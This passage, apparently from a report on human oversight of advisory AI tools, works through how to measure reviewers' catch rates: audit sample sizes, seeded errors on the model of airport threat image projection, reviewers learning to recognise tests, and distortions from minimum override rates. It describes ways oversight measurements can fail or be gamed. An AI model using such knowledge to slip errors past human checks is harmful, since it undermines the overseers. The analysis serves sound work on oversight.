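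where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two catch rates. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², in which 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% chance. In this example the answer is 7.84 × 0.48 ÷ 0.04, or about 95 errors in each period.

The auditors don't know in advance which recommendations are wrong, so they have to check many correct ones to find 95 errors.

| Fall in the catch rate | Errors needed per period | Cases to audit if the tool errs 10% of the time | Cases to audit if it errs 1% of the time |
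|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to 30% | 40 | 400 | 4,000 |
| 60% to 40% | 95 | 950 | 9,500 |
| 60% to 50% | 385 | 3,850 | 38,500 |

At ten minutes a case, 950 cases take about four weeks of one person's time and 9,500 take most of a working year. The organisation then has to repeat the work for the second period. These figures assume that each error is an independent test. If a few reviewers handle most of the cases and differ a lot in skill, the organisation may need considerably more cases, although comparing each reviewer with their own earlier results reduces this problem.

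### Why better advice is harder to oversee

Oversight becomes harder to measure as a tool improves, partly because a tenfold drop in the error rate means auditing ten times as many cases, as the table shows. A team that handles 200 cases a week would need about 11 months to accumulate 9,500, and the supplier might replace the tool before then.

The overall override rate also becomes less informative as the tool makes fewer errors. If the tool errs 10% of the time, a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 40% lowers the override rate by two percentage points. If it errs 1% of the time, the same fall lowers the override rate by only 0.2 points, which an ordinary change in the case mix could easily hide.

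The auditors' mistakes also matter more when the tool errs less often. Suppose auditors find every real error but also wrongly mark 1% of correct recommendations as errors. In 10,000 cases, they would record 1,000 real errors and 90 false ones for a tool that errs 10% of the time, but 100 real errors and 99 false ones for a tool that errs 1% of the time. Reviewers will have accepted nearly all of the wrongly marked recommendations, and the audit will count these as missed errors. If reviewers catch 60% of real errors and override 3% of correct advice with both tools, the audit will report a catch rate of about 55% for the first tool and 32% for the second. A manager might conclude that the reviewers had stopped paying attention, when only the tool had changed.

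People may also become less attentive. According to the European Union paper, vigilance declines when errors are rare. The forum post *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* calls this an accuracy–trust paradox, because people trust an accurate system more and are then less likely to notice when it fails. The post criticises Article 14 for not addressing this.

A decline in the catch rate does less damage when the tool is more accurate. If reviewers go from catching 60% of a tool's errors to catching 40%, missed errors rise from 40 to 60 per 1,000 cases when the tool is wrong 10% of the time, but only from four to six when it is wrong 1% of the time. Detecting that smaller increase would be worth a year of auditing for chemotherapy doses, but not for restaurant recommendations.

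### Seeded errors and airport screening

Measurement takes much less work with seeded errors because the organisation already knows which recommendations are wrong. It needs about 95 seeded errors in each period to detect the fall from 60% to 40%, and it doesn't have to audit thousands of ordinary cases.

Airport security already uses a similar check, called threat image projection. According to the European Union paper, software inserts realistic images of fictional threats into screeners' X-ray images at unpredictable times during their normal work. Screeners have to respond as they would to a real threat, and they immediately see whether they caught it. Their results also help determine what further training they need. The paper says that this keeps screeners alert and prevents complacency, but it gives no detection rates, so it is better evidence that the method is practical than that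 it works.

Even if the method works well in airports, the precedent has limits. A screener has to find an object in a picture, while the reviewer of an advisory AI has to reject a plausible recommendation, which may match the reviewer's own mistaken first view. Fictional threats also test only the dangers that somebody thought to include. And if the tests do keep screeners alert, the scores may overstate how well they would perform without regular tests. This isn't a problem for an airport that never stops testing, but an employer that tests staff for one month a year could overestimate their performance in the other eleven.

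Seeding errors more often produces results sooner but may change how reviewers behave. If the team that handles 200 cases a week has a tool that errs 1% of the time, and the employer seeds errors in another 1% of cases, it will take about 11 months to collect 95. Seeding 5% of cases shortens this to less than ten weeks, but reviewers will then see wrong advice about 6% of the time instead of 1%. They may become more careful than usual, or lose trust in a good tool. The employer can reduce the loss of trust by telling staff that the tests exist and identifying each one afterwards, so that nobody counts it against the tool.

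### What can go wrong with the tests

Telling reviewers afterwards which cases were tests also helps them learn to spot tests. Suppose reviewers catch 40% of real errors but recognise half of the seeded errors as tests and always reject those. If they catch 40% of the other half, their measured catch rate is 70%. An employer can make its tests harder to spot by reusing the tool's real mistakes, which the audit will have uncovered. It can also compare the catch rates for seeded and real errors. If reviewers do much better on the seeded errors, they have probably learned to recognise them, or the seeded errors are too easy.

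The risk to real cases is more serious. If reviewers catch 60% of 95 seeded errors, they accept the other 38. Missing a fictional threat at an airport does no harm because the threat exists only on the screen, but hospital software would have to cancel every wrong order before anyone could act on it, and a failure could injure a patient. Even the errors that reviewers catch take time away from patients who may need it.

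Seeded errors therefore make sense in live work only when the organisation can reliably withdraw them in time. For decisions about bail or child protection, it would be safer to add wrong advice to closed cases and give them to staff as an exercise. People who know they are doing an exercise will probably take more care than usual, so the share of errors they catch is best treated as an upper limit on what they would catch in live work. The UK regulator's toolkit lists a related technique, "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information, as an option.

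Requiring a minimum override rate is a poor substitute for these checks, because reviewers can meet it without exercising better judgment. Suppose a reviewer sees 1,000 recommendations, 10 of them wrong, and overrides four wrong ones and six correct ones. The override rate is 1%, and there are 12 wrong final decisions: six missed errors and six mistaken overrides. If a manager then requires a 5% rate, the reviewer can meet it by overriding another 40 recommendations at random. On average, these will include fewer than one of the six remaining errors, and the number of wrong decisions will rise from 12 to about 52. The reviewer could instead make trivial changes to advice that hardly matters, which would do less damage but make the 5% rate an even weaker sign of independent judgment than the 1% rate was.

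Regulation could create a similar incentive. Laux and Ruschemeier note that Article 14 names automation bias but no other bias, so a provider might try to comply by encouraging overseers to doubt the system too much. Rejecting good advice would then harm the employer and the people affected by the decisions, so an organisation should always report the false override rate alongside the catch rate. The audit supplies this rate with little extra work, because the advice is correct in most cases in a random sample.

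An organisation should also decide before the first test how low a catch rate would require action. Otherwise it will be easy to explain away a bad result. It might respond by reducing caseloads, retraining staff or taking the tool out of use. The UK regulator suggests having a fallback, such as a return to manual work, in case reviewers find a serious problem. But manual work requires staff who can still do the job without the tool, and an organisation that never measures unaided skill may not discover that its staff have lost it until the fallback is needed.
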